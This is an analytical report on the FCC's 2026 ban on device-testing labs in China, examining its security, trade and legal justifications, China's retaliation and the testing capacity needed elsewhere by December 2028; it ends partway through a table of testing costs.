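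The FCC has a better case on theft because, as Carr said in October, labs often see products months before competitors can buy them. A dishonest employee could photograph a circuit board or pass a list of chips to a rival without changing any measurements. Neither the telecommunication certification body (TCB) nor a later check on the product would detect the theft.

The main official support for this concern is a letter that the Justice Department's National Security Division sent the FCC on 13 May 2025. According to the FCC's summary, the division warned that foreign adversaries who infiltrated the programme could exploit it "on a broad scale", perhaps by taking intellectual property and business intelligence from American companies. The division chairs the committee that advises the FCC on the security risks of foreign ownership in telecommunications, so its view deserves some weight.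 But the summary describes a possible risk and does not mention any actual thefts.

The Justice Department sent the letter nine days before the FCC banned labs owned or controlled by the Chinese state, and "infiltrate" describes such labs well. In April 2026 the FCC used the same letter to support faster reviews for labs in the United States and partner countries. The passage the FCC cited gives much less reason to exclude the Shenzhen branch of a Swiss company.

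The FCC's one concrete story about copying comes from Patrick McGee's 2025 book *Apple in China*. Apple released the iPhone X, its first phone with Face ID, in late 2017. By April 2018, Apple executives were stunned by how closely new phones from Huawei, Oppo and Vivo resembled it. Kevan Parekh, now Apple's chief financial officer, noted similarities in the wallpaper, portrait lighting controls and marketing videos.

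Anyone could have copied those features after buying the phone or watching Apple's advertisements. A radio lab has no reason to see a marketing video. The FCC does not report which lab tested the iPhone X or show that any lab leaked its design. The story therefore shows that Chinese companies copied Apple quickly, but not how they did it.

The iPhone X also illustrates a larger problem with the theft argument. Chinese factories assembled it, so many people at Apple's manufacturers and suppliers knew about its parts before launch. The same is true of most products that companies test in Shenzhen because they make them nearby. A lab may have a finished prototype for two weeks, while the factory needs the drawings, the parts and the assembly instructions. Moving the test to Taiwan removes one possible source of leaks, but the factory in China remains a larger one.

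The ban would help more with products that a company designs and makes outside China but tests there, though there are no public figures on how many such products there are. It could also protect a small Chinese company from a nearby rival with connections at the lab, although the FCC is mainly concerned about American companies. The FCC considers the risk greatest for new technologies that need Pre-Approval Guidance (PAG), but companies already use trusted labs for most of those.

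The claims about theft in the FCC's record are broad. Cetecom, a testing company with a commercial interest in more domestic testing, told the FCC that testing in the US reduces the risk of theft and foreign surveillance. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, listed China's cyberattacks, corporate espionage and pressure on companies to transfer technology. These are good reasons to expect the Chinese government to want access to American designs, but the FCC cites no example of it getting them from a test lab.

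The FCC itself seemed unsure. In April 2026 it asked whether theft was a serious enough risk to justify banning the labs, and whether MRAs "meaningfully reduce" that risk. There is little reason to think they do, because an MRA is an agreement between countries to accept each other's test results. If Cambodia signed a trade agreement, for example, that would not make a recognised lab there better at keeping secrets.

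A narrower rule could deal with some of the risk. Manufacturers could keep design files away from labs that need only a working sample, or the FCC could bar labs from testing products that compete with their owners' products. A phone maker that is not on any US security list can still own a recognised lab if the lab meets the impartiality rules. The FCC asked about contractual and technical safeguards in its April proposal, so it knew it had options besides restricting labs by location.

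### Legal reach

The FCC wants to be able to question a lab and punish it if it lies. In April it argued that American labs must answer its inquiries under US law, while companies in countries such as China have "abused the protections of the Hague Service Convention" to avoid responsibility. Under the convention, legal papers for a company in China go through a government office, which can take many months.

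Serving legal papers on companies in China is a real problem for the FCC, but its examples are manufacturers, such as the doorbell maker Eken, not laboratories. The October rule leaves those manufacturers in China, so the FCC will still have to serve papers on them there.

The FCC also has a simpler penalty for labs. It can withdraw a lab's recognition, which may destroy much of the lab's business, without having to collect a fine through a Chinese court. This threat is less useful when a lab is about to close anyway, or when its owners can open another one under a new name.

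Chinese law creates a more serious difficulty. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Chinese officials could therefore secretly demand a prototype's details from a lab and, in a dispute, order the lab not to give its own records to the FCC.

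The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) made the first part of this argument in an April 2025 letter, and the FCC adopted it a year later. The agency wrote that a government has the most power over labs it owns, but can also influence labs whose staff and testing are under its jurisdiction.

These concerns also apply, in part, to Western-owned labs. The FCC can serve papers on an American company at its headquarters, and a Swiss group with offices in the United States has too much business there to ignore the agency. Western ownership therefore largely solves the problem of serving papers. It does much less to prevent coercion, because the engineers in Shenzhen live under Chinese law whoever owns their employer, and managers in Geneva might never learn of a secret demand.

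In FDD's view, a German company's control of a lab in China would not make the lab safe, even if the lab had no state-owned partner. If FDD is right, the FCC's 2025 ownership test was too weak, and a ban based on location makes sense.

The FCC did not adopt FDD's remedy, which was to move testing gradually to America and a few close allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the EU. The FCC noted that all of these have MRAs with the United States, which also makes labs in Taiwan more likely to keep their recognition. But its own list of reciprocal economies includes Cambodia and Bangladesh, which are not among America's closest allies.

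The FCC argued that labs in partner countries are "similarly bound by the laws of the reciprocal international agreements". This is doubtful because such agreements mostly bind governments. Mutual recognition agreements at least give the FCC a foreign authority to contact and a procedure for challenging a telecommunication certification body's competence. The trade agreement clause the FCC quotes for Malaysia only promises fair treatment for American testing bodies, and gives the FCC no obvious way to make a Malaysian lab respond to inquiries.

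In a footnote, the FCC also points out that people are even harder to reach in countries outside the Hague convention. Taiwan is outside the convention, but a lab there may still cooperate fully because of its relationship with the United States and its desire to keep its recognition.

### What China accepts from American labs

China has three main approval systems for electronics. China Compulsory Certification (CCC) covers the safety and electromagnetic compatibility of many household and computing products. Radio type approval covers transmitters and is the closest equivalent to FCC certification. Phones and other equipment that connects to public telecommunications networks also need a network access licence. China's market regulator oversees CCC, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs the other two.

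All three systems generally require tests at labs in China that the authorities have approved. However, suppliers of certain lower-risk products can declare that their products comply with the CCC rules, and Chinese certification bodies can sometimes use foreign safety results from an international scheme. A recognised lab in Shenzhen can test a phone's radio for both countries, but a lab in Texas normally cannot test it for the Chinese market.

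The FCC's basic complaint about reciprocity is sound. American testing companies can enter the Chinese market by opening a lab in China or finding a Chinese partner, but they cannot test products for that market in the United States. A partnership can also cause trouble with the FCC, as it did for UL-CCIC.

The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, asked the FCC to reconsider its 2025 refusal to exclude labs by country. The FCC cites the institute and RF Safety Laboratory for the argument that American testing will "hollow out" without reciprocity. This is plausible because Chinese labs can spread the cost of their equipment over work for two large markets, and so charge less in both. American labs tested 3.6 per cent of newly certified devices in 2024, compared with 31 per cent of applications in 2007.

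The lack of reciprocity probably explains only part of that fall, because electronics manufacturers had moved their factories to Asia anyway. Even if China accepted American test reports, a company in Shenzhen would still prefer a nearby lab. American labs might gain work from American exporters to China, but little of the testing of earbuds and smart speakers would return to the United States.

Each government blames the other for the lack of a bilateral mutual recognition agreement. In October the FCC described China as one of the countries that "deny reciprocal treatment" to American labs. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026) reports the Chinese Commerce Ministry's statement that China had repeatedly proposed talks on such an agreement and that the American side had responded negatively.

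Both complaints could be true. The United States may have refused to negotiate, while China may have offered talks without promising to accept test reports from American laboratories. The ministry gave no dates or terms, and the FCC's April document does not address the claim. The US Trade Representative would have been responsible for the negotiations, so a refusal might not have come from the FCC.

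CKC Certification Services, an American telecommunication certification body, sensibly proposed that the United States first seek a mutual recognition agreement (MRA) with China and restrict labs there only if China refused. The 25 months before the ban leave time for such talks. But the FCC has not explained whether it would accept Chinese labs again under an MRA, given what it says about Chinese law.

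In April, the FCC considered banning labs in foreign adversary countries, which would have kept labs in China out even after a trade deal between the two governments. Without such a rule, the security reasons would lose their effect once there was a deal. The 2025 ownership ban would still exclude state-owned labs, but it did not apply to most labs in China.

The choice of countries also suggests that trade policy strongly influenced the October rule. Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, introduced the April measures by calling national security a top priority. Yet the FCC excluded labs in India and Thailand without accusing them of spying. It supported its proposal by citing President Trump's 2025 policies on trade reciprocity, which is a legitimate aim of trade policy but does not make devices safer.

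The new rule is quite similar to China's practice. China generally requires tests to be done within its borders but lets some foreign-owned labs there do them. From December 2028 the United States will require tests to be done at home or in partner countries, and will probably still accept some Chinese-owned labs in either place. The American rule is somewhat more open because it accepts labs in dozens of other countries.

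### Audits as an alternative

Several companies and trade groups wanted the FCC to catch bad labs through audits and checks on products already on sale. SGS North America, whose parent company has a large lab in Shenzhen, suggested that the FCC choose the products to check, write directly to the companies that hold the approvals, and have its own staff make the final decision in each case. At present, TCBs mostly check products they approved themselves.

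The Consumer Technology Association wanted the FCC to focus on the testing itself and investigate any TCB that approved products without proper tests. The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, called for proportionate rules and worried about how far the FCC's proposals went. Branches of Eurofins, a European testing group, suggested more monitoring of labs that handle many products. They also suggested more checks on labs in foreign adversary countries, which would treat China differently without excluding every lab there.

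Random checks are much better at finding a lab that cheats routinely than at finding one act of sabotage. If TCBs choose 5 per cent of approved products at random, and a lab has written false reports for 33 approved products, the chance that the TCBs choose at least one of the 33 is 1 − 0.95³³, or about 82 per cent. If the lab has lied about only one product, the chance is 5 per cent.

The TCB would also have to send the product to a different lab, and the product would have to fail, but a radio with a copied report may be one that would have passed a real test. Comparing the reports themselves would be a cheaper way to find this kind of fraud. IPVM, a security camera industry publication, told the FCC in 2024 that investigators needed a more modern database of approvals. Software that looked for identical graphs in different reports could search every application, including those from US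 labs.

The FCC agreed with much of this. In April it promised to take a more active role in checks after sale and told its engineers to publish serious failures. It also pointed out that labs, not only manufacturers, can break its rules by submitting false results. The FCC can ask other authorities to seize illegal equipment or prosecute people who knowingly lie. Many commenters had presented these measures as a substitute for the ban, but the FCC treated them as an addition to it.

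Audits cannot completely replace the ban, because even a perfect check of a finished phone would not show whether someone had copied its design or whether a Chinese official had visited the lab. If the main danger is theft of secrets, banning labs by location is a cruder but more direct way to reduce it. Audits would deal better with false test results, because they would also catch a careless lab in Germany or California.

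The FCC could also have combined the two ideas. Nemko, a Norwegian testing company, pointed out that Canada requires checks after sale to be done in labs its authorities recognise in Canada or partner countries, though Nemko did not ask the FCC to copy the policy. Under such a rule, a company could still certify its earbuds in Shenzhen, but the lab there would know that a lab in Canada or Japan might later repeat its measurements. This would make false reports riskier for the lab without moving every test out of China.

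Audits require staff, and the FCC was already complaining of limited resources in April. A ban is easier to administer because officials only need to look at a lab's address. The agency could have charged for extra checks, an option it raised that month along with a possible $20,000 fee. It has not published a comparison of how many false reports audits and a ban would each prevent.

The FCC wrote in April that there was "overwhelming support" for encouraging companies to use trusted labs, and nobody opposed such incentives in the comments. Commenters were more divided on a ban. Think tanks and some testing companies favoured it, while several industry groups preferred closer supervision. Not all American labs wanted the widest possible rule, and one of their trade groups asked for narrower language on accreditation, according to Law360.

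### The dispute over WTO rules

China's State Administration for Market Regulation objected on different grounds, arguing that the FCC's plans broke the rule against discrimination in two articles of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Article 2.1 covers technical regulations, and Article 5.1.1 covers conformity assessment, the procedures countries use to check whether products meet their rules. In its April document, the FCC treated this as an objection to the requirement that labs report where their employees work.

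The FCC replied that these articles do not apply to the requirements that testing bodies must meet to get accreditation. It then quoted Article 2.1, but apparently from the 1979 code of the Tokyo Round of trade talks, which the current agreement replaced in 1995. The FCC's quotation begins "Parties shall ensure", while the current agreement says "Members" and has a shorter Article 2.1. The FCC's link also leads to a file with "tokyo" in the name.

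The mistake is embarrassing but probably does not decide the dispute, because both versions forbid worse treatment of imported products. The FCC's failure to quote Article 5.1.1, which is closer to the subject, matters more. Under the current text, a country must give foreign suppliers access to conformity assessment on terms no less favourable than those for domestic suppliers in a comparable situation.

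The FCC can reasonably argue that this article protects companies selling products, not the labs that want to test them. A Shenzhen earbud maker can still apply for certification, and an American competitor must also use a recognised lab. Another article only encourages governments to admit foreign testing bodies on equal terms, so China would find it hard to claim that its labs have a right to FCC recognition.

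However, the agreement's definition of conformity assessment procedures expressly includes accreditation, which weakens the FCC's broad reply. A manufacturer could also argue that the rule is formally equal but unequal in practice. An American company can test near its own factory, while a Chinese company must send its prototypes abroad. An Indian manufacturer could complain that its competitors in Indonesia get better treatment because their government signed a trade agreement.

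These problems are more serious under the October ban than under the reporting requirement. A lab that reports 40 employees in Shenzhen to the FCC can continue working for now, but it will have to stop after November 2028. The United States would probably defend the ban on national security grounds, which WTO rules allow in some circumstances. It would then have to explain why a trade agreement makes the security risk acceptable.

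The FCC also answered China by quoting the US Trade Representative's finding that China has a long record of violating WTO rules. This does not show that the FCC's measures comply with those rules, though it may be a good political reply, particularly since China's own testing rules favour domestic labs. China would gain little from winning a WTO case soon, because the losing government can delay a ruling by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped functioning in 2019.

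### The FCC's authority under American law

The FCC's best legal support for the ban is section 302(e) of the Communications Act, which lets it use private organisations for testing and certification and set "such qualifications and standards as it deems appropriate" for them. Congress did not require the FCC to recognise every competent lab, and the agency could presumably have done all the testing itself.

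The words "as it deems appropriate" especially help the FCC. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, but it accepted that Congress can expressly give an agency discretion, as Section 302(e) appears to do. An opponent would have to argue that a lab's country is not a "qualification", or that the discretion covers only technical competence.

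The FCC's other legal claims are weaker. In April it listed more than a dozen provisions, including a wiretapping law that mostly concerns telephone companies. It also cited the Secure Equipment Act, but that law requires the agency to refuse approval to equipment on the Covered List and does not regulate who tests other products. These laws show that Congress wanted the FCC to consider national security, which supports the public interest argument even if they do not directly authorise the ban.

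The theft argument depends most on a generous reading of section 302, which is about equipment that causes interference. Stealing a phone's design does not affect its radio signal. The FCC asserted in a footnote that concerns about intellectual property fall "squarely" within its responsibility for innovation, national security and the integrity of the programme. A court might accept that a lab has to keep its clients' secrets to be trustworthy, but it would be less likely to accept that the FCC can regulate industrial espionage in general.

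Even with clear authority, the FCC must give a reasoned explanation for its rule, and this may be where the rule is most open to challenge. In May 2025 the FCC doubted whether excluding labs by location would work and promised to study their ownership reports first. It then postponed those reports indefinitely. Opponents could argue that it reversed its position without obtaining the information it had said it needed.

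The FCC can answer that agencies may change policy if they acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. It could point to the labs it removed in 2025 and 2026, the false reports and China's refusal to accept American tests. It does not need to show that a ban is the best possible policy. Its case would be stronger if it explained in the final order why audits were not enough, because commenters had directly raised that alternative.

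Courts also tend to defer more to the government on national security. In its April document the FCC quoted a 1981 Supreme Court case, *Haig v. Agee*, on the overriding importance of the nation's security. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington largely upheld the FCC's ban on new equipment from the Chinese camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, but ordered the agency to narrow its definition of "critical infrastructure". A challenge to the lab rule could end similarly, with the court upholding the ban but sending a badly drafted part back to the FCC.

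An American testing company with a private lab in Shenzhen would probably have the strongest case against the ban. It could show that it would lose business, and the FCC could not easily claim that the company is beyond the reach of American law.

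## China's response and the Trump–Xi meeting

On 30 October 2026, the day after the vote, China's Commerce Ministry called on the United States to withdraw the lab rule immediately. A spokesperson accused the FCC of ignoring repeated Chinese protests and of violating the "important consensus" between the two countries' leaders, Xinhua reported. The ministry said China would take "further necessary measures" to protect its interests if the United States went ahead. It also predicted higher costs for American companies and consumers, and said it was still open to talks.

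Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the same day that Beijing deplored and opposed Washington's treatment of Chinese businesses, according to China Daily's *China slams US restrictions on Chinese telecom carriers, testing labs* (2026). As the headline indicates, he was also protesting restrictions on telecom carriers.

The Commerce Ministry wrote of "further" measures because China had already retaliated against the FCC. In Global Times' *China urges US to immediately revoke FCC restrictions on Chinese testing labs* (2026), the spokesperson says China had taken countermeasures over previous restrictions, a line missing from Xinhua's English report. The spokesperson was almost certainly referring to a package China announced on 5 August, twelve weeks before the vote.

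China does not appear to have announced any countermeasure against the October rule by early December, though it had threatened in August to respond to any new American restrictions. Five weeks of silence is weak evidence that it never will, because the August package was partly a response to an FCC ban on new drones that was by then more than seven months old. China also loses little by waiting, since its labs can keep working for the American market until the end of November 2028.

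### What China did in August

China presented the August package as a response to the FCC and to the Department of Homeland Security, which had added more than 40 Chinese entities to its forced-labour list on 31 July. According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), the department added them one day after a video call between the two countries' chief trade negotiators.

Two of the measures concerned testing and certification. The Commerce Ministry put Compliance Testing LLC, of Mesa, Arizona, on a countermeasure list, and nobody in China may now do business or cooperate with it. The Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面新闻) published the text of the order in *中国宣布5项对美反制措施* (2026). The ministry accused the company of helping the FCC to endanger China's sovereignty, security and development interests, but did not say how it had helped.

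A Shenzhen earbud maker therefore cannot send its samples to Compliance Testing, even after the FCC stops accepting reports from Shenzhen labs. Losing one American lab makes little difference to Chinese manufacturers. China could use the same law against many more, but that would also hurt these manufacturers, which will need foreign labs to keep selling in the United States. The ministry may have listed only one lab for this reason.

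The other measure concerned China Compulsory Certification (CCC). Factories with CCC approval must accept follow-up inspections, and Chinese certification bodies could previously delegate them to certification bodies in the United States. Chinese regulators suspended this practice on 5 August. An American factory that exports to China presumably now has to wait for inspectors from elsewhere.

The suspension was retaliation, but it also strengthened the FCC's October complaint that China did not treat American testing bodies equally, because it took a job away from some of them.

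In the rest of the package, China tightened its controls on exports of drones, drone parts and related technology to the United States, apparently in response to the FCC's drone ban. Officials now review each application strictly, and exporters cannot use simplified licensing. American companies that want to replace Chinese drones with their own may find it harder to buy Chinese parts.

The Commerce Ministry also opened a national security investigation into imported office machines that print and copy. It covers machines whose built-in or driver software foreigners have developed, tested or maintained, so it affects Japanese manufacturers as well as American ones. The ministry has until August 2027 to finish and can extend the deadline. Six more organisations went on the countermeasure list over American sanctions related to Xinjiang, which did not involve the FCC.

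The Commerce Ministry called its response "generally restrained", according to Xinhua's *China places U.S. firm Compliance Testing LLC on countermeasure list* (2026). That is a fair description of the two testing measures, which affected one company and one kind of inspection. The package did not restrict American-owned labs in China.

### The meeting in Shenzhen

Some news outlets linked the vote to an approaching summit, as in The Star's *US bans Chinese labs from testing electronics ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Trump and Xi next met on 19 November, three weeks after the vote, in Shenzhen, where China hosted Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders on 18 and 19 November. The Star also said the rule was aimed at labs with alleged military ties, although the rule applies to every lab in China.

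The public accounts of the meeting do not mention test labs. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), covers drugs, illegal immigration, online fraud, the safety of artificial intelligence and Taiwan. On trade, Xi asked the two sides to communicate more and address each other's concerns. Xinhua's account also does not mention the FCC or a mutual recognition agreement (MRA).

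The Chinese government had condemned the lab rule less than three weeks earlier and would have had good reason to publicise a protest by Xi. The omission suggests that Xi did not make the labs a priority. They could still have come up privately, perhaps between officials, as one of the trade "concerns" that Xi left unspecified.

Trump began the meeting by praising the Board of Trade, which the two leaders had agreed to create in May, saying it had brought "greater balance to a very lopsided relationship" (Renshaw and Singh, 2026, *Trump says Board of Trade has brought 'greater balance' to US-China ties*). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described hand-holding and a brief hug, but also unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. A rule on radio testing that takes effect in 2028 would have been minor compared with those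 disputes.

The leaders' next opportunity to meet was the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. On 5 December Trump announced that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) had reported in July that Washington was cutting back the summit's agenda and saw the event as the setting for another meeting with Xi. There was no public sign in early December that either side planned to raise the issue of the labs there.

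### What the two leaders had already agreed

Trump and Xi began the current trade truce on 30 October 2025 in Busan, South Korea. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. China suspended new controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Both governments were willing to bargain over at least some security measures, but the terms they announced did not cover the FCC or test labs.

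Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed on the Board of Trade. Xi made a state visit to Washington in September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the visit as progress towards a "fair and reciprocal relationship". Reuters' *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, start a dialogue on artificial intelligence and extend the truce by two months. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xi called a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability".

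None of these reported terms prevents the FCC from excluding labs in China. When the Commerce Ministry accused the FCC of violating the leaders' consensus, it did not identify a specific promise. In August it made the same accusation about both the FCC measures and the forced-labour listings, which have little in common except that they restrict Chinese companies.

Chinese officials seem to interpret the consensus as a general promise not to add restrictions while relations are improving. American officials have acted as though the truce covers only the tariffs and export controls it names. Both interpretations are inferences from the two governments' actions, since neither has published a shared definition. The FCC did not break the truce under the American interpretation, but almost any new measure against a Chinese company would break it under the Chinese one.

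The dates slightly weaken the Chinese complaint. The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, and the two-month extension moves that to about 10 January 2027. The FCC voted during the truce, but the lab ban will begin almost two years after the current extension ends.

### The other FCC measures China complains of

In August the Commerce Ministry accused the FCC of repeatedly overstretching national security since the Busan meeting. It listed restrictions on telecom operations, test labs, drones, consumer routers and submarine cables, and more recent ones on advanced robots and power inverters, which convert the output of solar panels or batteries into mains electricity. Because the ban on labs linked to the Chinese state took effect before Busan, the complaint about labs was probably about later actions, including the removals of February 2026 and the April proposal.

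Several of these measures apply to far more than Chinese products, as the table shows.

| FCC measure | What it restricts | Does it target only China? |
|---|---|---|
| Drones, December 2025 | New models of drones, and important drone parts, from any foreign country | No, it covers all foreign production |
| Consumer routers, March 2026 | New models from any foreign country | No, it covers all foreign production |
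| Components, July 2026 | New devices with "smart" components from companies on the Covered List | No, it depends on the company, but most of those listed are Chinese |
| Test labs, October 2026 | Testing in economies without a reciprocal agreement | No, but labs in China do most of the testing it will stop |

The first two bans, on drones and routers, are broader than news reports often suggest. *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* describes them as bans on Chinese drones and Chinese-made routers. They do cover Chinese products, and the Chinese company DJI had long dominated the American drone market. But the router ban applies to an American brand that manufactures in Vietnam just as it does to a Chinese brand that manufactures in Shenzhen, unless the government grants it a conditional approval.

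The component rule depends on who made a device's parts, not where it was assembled, so a camera from Shenzhen can still get approval if none of its parts come from a listed company. This rule comes closer to targeting particular Chinese companies than the drone and router bans do, although the Covered List also includes the Russian software company Kaspersky.

Of the four, only the lab rule lets a country exempt itself by signing an agreement. A mutual recognition agreement (MRA) could keep labs in Shenzhen in the programme, but it would not help DJI sell a new drone in the United States.

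By law, the FCC can add equipment to the Covered List only after another part of the government, such as a national security agency, has found that the equipment poses an unacceptable risk. The drone and router bans needed such a finding. The component and lab rules came from votes by the FCC's commissioners, so the agency had more control over their content and timing.

### Why the FCC voted three weeks before the summit

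The commissioners may have wanted to give Trump something to trade in Shenzhen. The lab rule would suit that purpose well, because it has a long delay and an obvious way out, a mutual recognition agreement with China. Trump could agree to negotiate one without asking the FCC to admit its rule was a mistake.

However, there is no public evidence that the United States offered China a deal on the labs. China says the American side responded negatively to its proposals for talks, which would be strange if Washington had wanted to use the rule as a bargaining chip. Analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the three summits of 2026. No concession was visible in Shenzhen, if the vote was meant to win one there.

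The delay to December 2028 is also poor evidence of a plan for Shenzhen. In early April, before any of the year's three summits, the FCC had already publicized a two-year phase-out. It also had a practical reason to wait, since manufacturers needed time to find other labs. The delay leaves room for negotiation, but that may be a side effect.

A more ordinary explanation is that the rule was ready. The comment period on the April proposal had closed in July, and Ma (2026) noted in *US FCC plan to bar Chinese testing labs* that the FCC announced the vote three weeks ahead. The agency usually holds one public meeting a month and publishes the agenda about that far in advance, so the notice was normal.

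Trump and Xi also met so often in 2026 that an FCC decision about China was likely to fall near one of their meetings. The April proposal came shortly before the Beijing summit, a September vote would have coincided with Xi's state visit, and a December vote could have come close to the G20.

The calendar explains the date of the vote, but Carr decides what goes on the agenda and could have held the rule back until after Shenzhen, so he was at least willing to accept the awkward timing. The FCC is also less separate from the White House than the phrase "independent agency" implies. In 2025 Trump ordered such agencies to submit their important rules for White House review, and that December Carr told a Senate committee that the FCC was not formally independent. The vote therefore probably did not surprise the White House, though there is no public record of anyone there choosing the date.

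The best explanation for the decision itself is that the United States kept adding technology restrictions during the truce, whether or not a summit was near. On 28 October 2025, two days before the Busan meeting, the FCC voted to tighten its rules on equipment from companies on the Covered List. The drone, router and component measures followed over the next nine months. CTB with Zhou Zhou called the October vote predictable and described it as part of a longer effort to put pressure on China's electronics industry.

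Other agencies acted similarly. The forced-labour listings came during trade talks, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the truce after Shenzhen. The FCC's only Democrat, Anna Gomez, had no obvious reason to help Trump gain leverage over Xi, so her vote for the lab rule suggests that the security and trade arguments had some appeal apart from that leverage.

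China did much the same in August, when it imposed countermeasures and said in the same statement that it valued stable trade relations. Both governments seem to have decided they could continue a limited conflict over technology as long as it did not disturb the tariff deal. The lab rule did not stop Trump from going to Shenzhen or Xi from accepting the invitation to Florida.

The rule could still become a bargaining chip, even if nobody designed it as one. The Board of Trade would be a natural place to start talks on a mutual recognition agreement (MRA). China would probably have to accept some test reports from labs in the United States, which would mean changing its own approval systems. The truce was due to expire in January 2027, nearly two years before the lab ban would take effect, so neither government had much reason to settle the question of labs first.

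## Moving the testing out of China by December 2028

Of every 100 applications for certification in 2025, about 82 used a lab in China and about 4 used one in the United States, according to the FCC data that CTB with Zhou Zhou reported. If the number of applications stays level, the labs that handled the other 18 will have to handle all 100 once the ban begins, about 5.6 times their 2025 load.

The FCC gave the industry 25 months from the vote. Labs outside China would have to double their certification work every ten months to increase it 5.6-fold in that time. China's share took 18 years to rise from 13 to 82 per cent.

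### How much work has to move

American labs could not realistically take over all of China's work. Their share of applications would have to rise from 3.6 to 85.9 per cent, about 24 times their 2025 load. If they only kept their current share of the testing done outside China, they would end up with about 20 per cent of the total, well above 3.6 per cent but still below the 31 per cent they had in 2007.

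The figure of 5.6 is probably a little low, because some of the labs outside China are in India, Thailand and other economies that have no mutual recognition agreement (MRA) with the United States. According to the FCC, labs in the United States and in MRA countries together tested 16.1 per cent of devices in 2024. If only those labs remained, they would need to do 6.2 times as much testing. The true figure may be between the two, since labs in some countries without an MRA will qualify through trade agreements.

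The number of applications may also change. If it grew by 5 per cent a year for three years, 5.6 would become about 6.5. But the FCC's bans on new foreign drones and routers remove some products from the queue, and more manufacturers could avoid some tests by using radio modules that are already certified.

The number of labs is less of a problem than it appears from these multiples. Around the time of the April proposal, 126 of the FCC's 591 recognised labs were in China, according to TechRadar's *Federal regulator to ban all Chinese labs from vetting US-bound devices*. These labs, about a fifth of the total, did four-fifths of the work, and on average each handled roughly 17 times as many applications as a lab elsewhere. The ratio is rough because it combines the 2025 shares with a lab count from 2026, when China had fewer labs.

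If the other 465 labs divided all the work equally, each would handle only about a third as much as the average lab in China did. But many of them may be small, or busy with cars, military equipment or products for other markets, so the number of labs does not measure how many hours of chamber time they could sell to a maker of earbuds.

### Labs in China are already dropping out

China had 171 recognised labs in April 2025, so TechRadar's count implies a loss of 45 in about a year. The FCC had named only 22 labs that it removed, refused or did not renew. Others may have let their recognition lapse, or the two counts may use different methods.

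On 13 November, two weeks after the October vote, the FCC withdrew recognition from another important lab, the Shenzhen branch of SGS-CSTC, which had tested earphones for HP and LG. *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake* (D'Attaray, 2026) reported that the Swiss group SGS owned 85 per cent of the business through its Hong Kong subsidiary and a Chinese state-owned company owned the other 15 per cent. The lab argued that SGS appointed seven of its ten directors and chose its general manager, but this made no difference because the state-owned stake was above the 10 per cent limit in the 2025 ownership rules.

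The FCC had warned the lab in May and opened proceedings in July, so customers who followed the case had about six months to prepare. Customers who didn't follow it had no time, because the FCC stopped accepting the lab's new measurements on the day of the order. December 2028 is therefore the latest possible date for testing in China, and a company whose lab has a state-owned shareholder may have to move its testing much sooner.

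### Chambers, engineers and accreditation

Many measurements require a shielded chamber, a metal room that keeps out broadcasts and phone signals. Absorbers on the walls stop the device's own signal from bouncing off them and distorting the readings. Testing phones requires more equipment, including a robot arm that moves a probe through a liquid-filled model of a head or body.

The quickest way to add capacity is to use existing chambers for longer. A lab that runs its chamber for 40 hours a week could in theory run it for all 168, but that is only 4.2 times as long. Running it nonstop would leave no time for maintenance and require several more shifts of engineers. Labs could also give FCC work priority over other jobs, which would shift the delays to customers testing products for Europe or Japan.

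Engineers may be harder to find than equipment. They have to choose which operating modes to test, recognise a faulty set-up and explain an odd result to the certification body. An inexperienced team can run a standard Bluetooth test fairly soon, but it needs more experience to test a new phone with many frequency bands.

A new lab also needs accreditation and FCC recognition, which can take longer than planned. In 2016, the FCC had to give unaccredited labs an extra year.

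If a testing group needed six months to choose a site and order a chamber, nine months to build and equip the lab, and six months for accreditation and recognition, it would have to start by March 2027 to open in December 2028. These durations are illustrative, but they show that a group that waits until 2028 to decide will probably miss the deadline unless it can expand a lab that the FCC already recognises.

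Although the long delay gives labs time to build, it also gives them a commercial reason to wait. Manufacturers can keep using cheaper labs in Shenzhen until the end of November 2028, so a test chamber that opens in Malaysia in 2027 could be half empty for a year. If Washington and Beijing then signed an MRA, the owner might never get the expected customers.

If too few of them do, queues could grow quickly. Suppose labs outside China can handle four times their 2025 workload by December 2028 but then receive 5.6 times their 2025 workload. After three months, a new customer would wait about five weeks, and the wait would grow by about 12 days every month. But many companies will probably have their early 2029 products tested in Shenzhen before the deadline, which would briefly reduce the work sent to other labs.

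### The cost of testing one product

Testing a device costs an estimated $400 to $1,300 in China and $3,000 to $4,000 in the United States, according to CE Pro's *The FCC is Banning Chinese Labs for Testing* (2026), which took the figures from Tom's Hardware. Labs in Taiwan and Europe also charge more than those in China, but CE Pro does not give their prices. These prices are almost certainly for a simple device, since a phone needs far more tests.

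The table uses the midpoint of each range for China and the United States. The other numbers are assumptions: a $2,000 fee in Taiwan or Malaysia, $200 to send samples there from Shenzhen, $300 to send them to the United States, and half the original fee for a repeat test.

| Place of testing | Passes first time | Fails once, then passes | Extra cost over Shenzhen |
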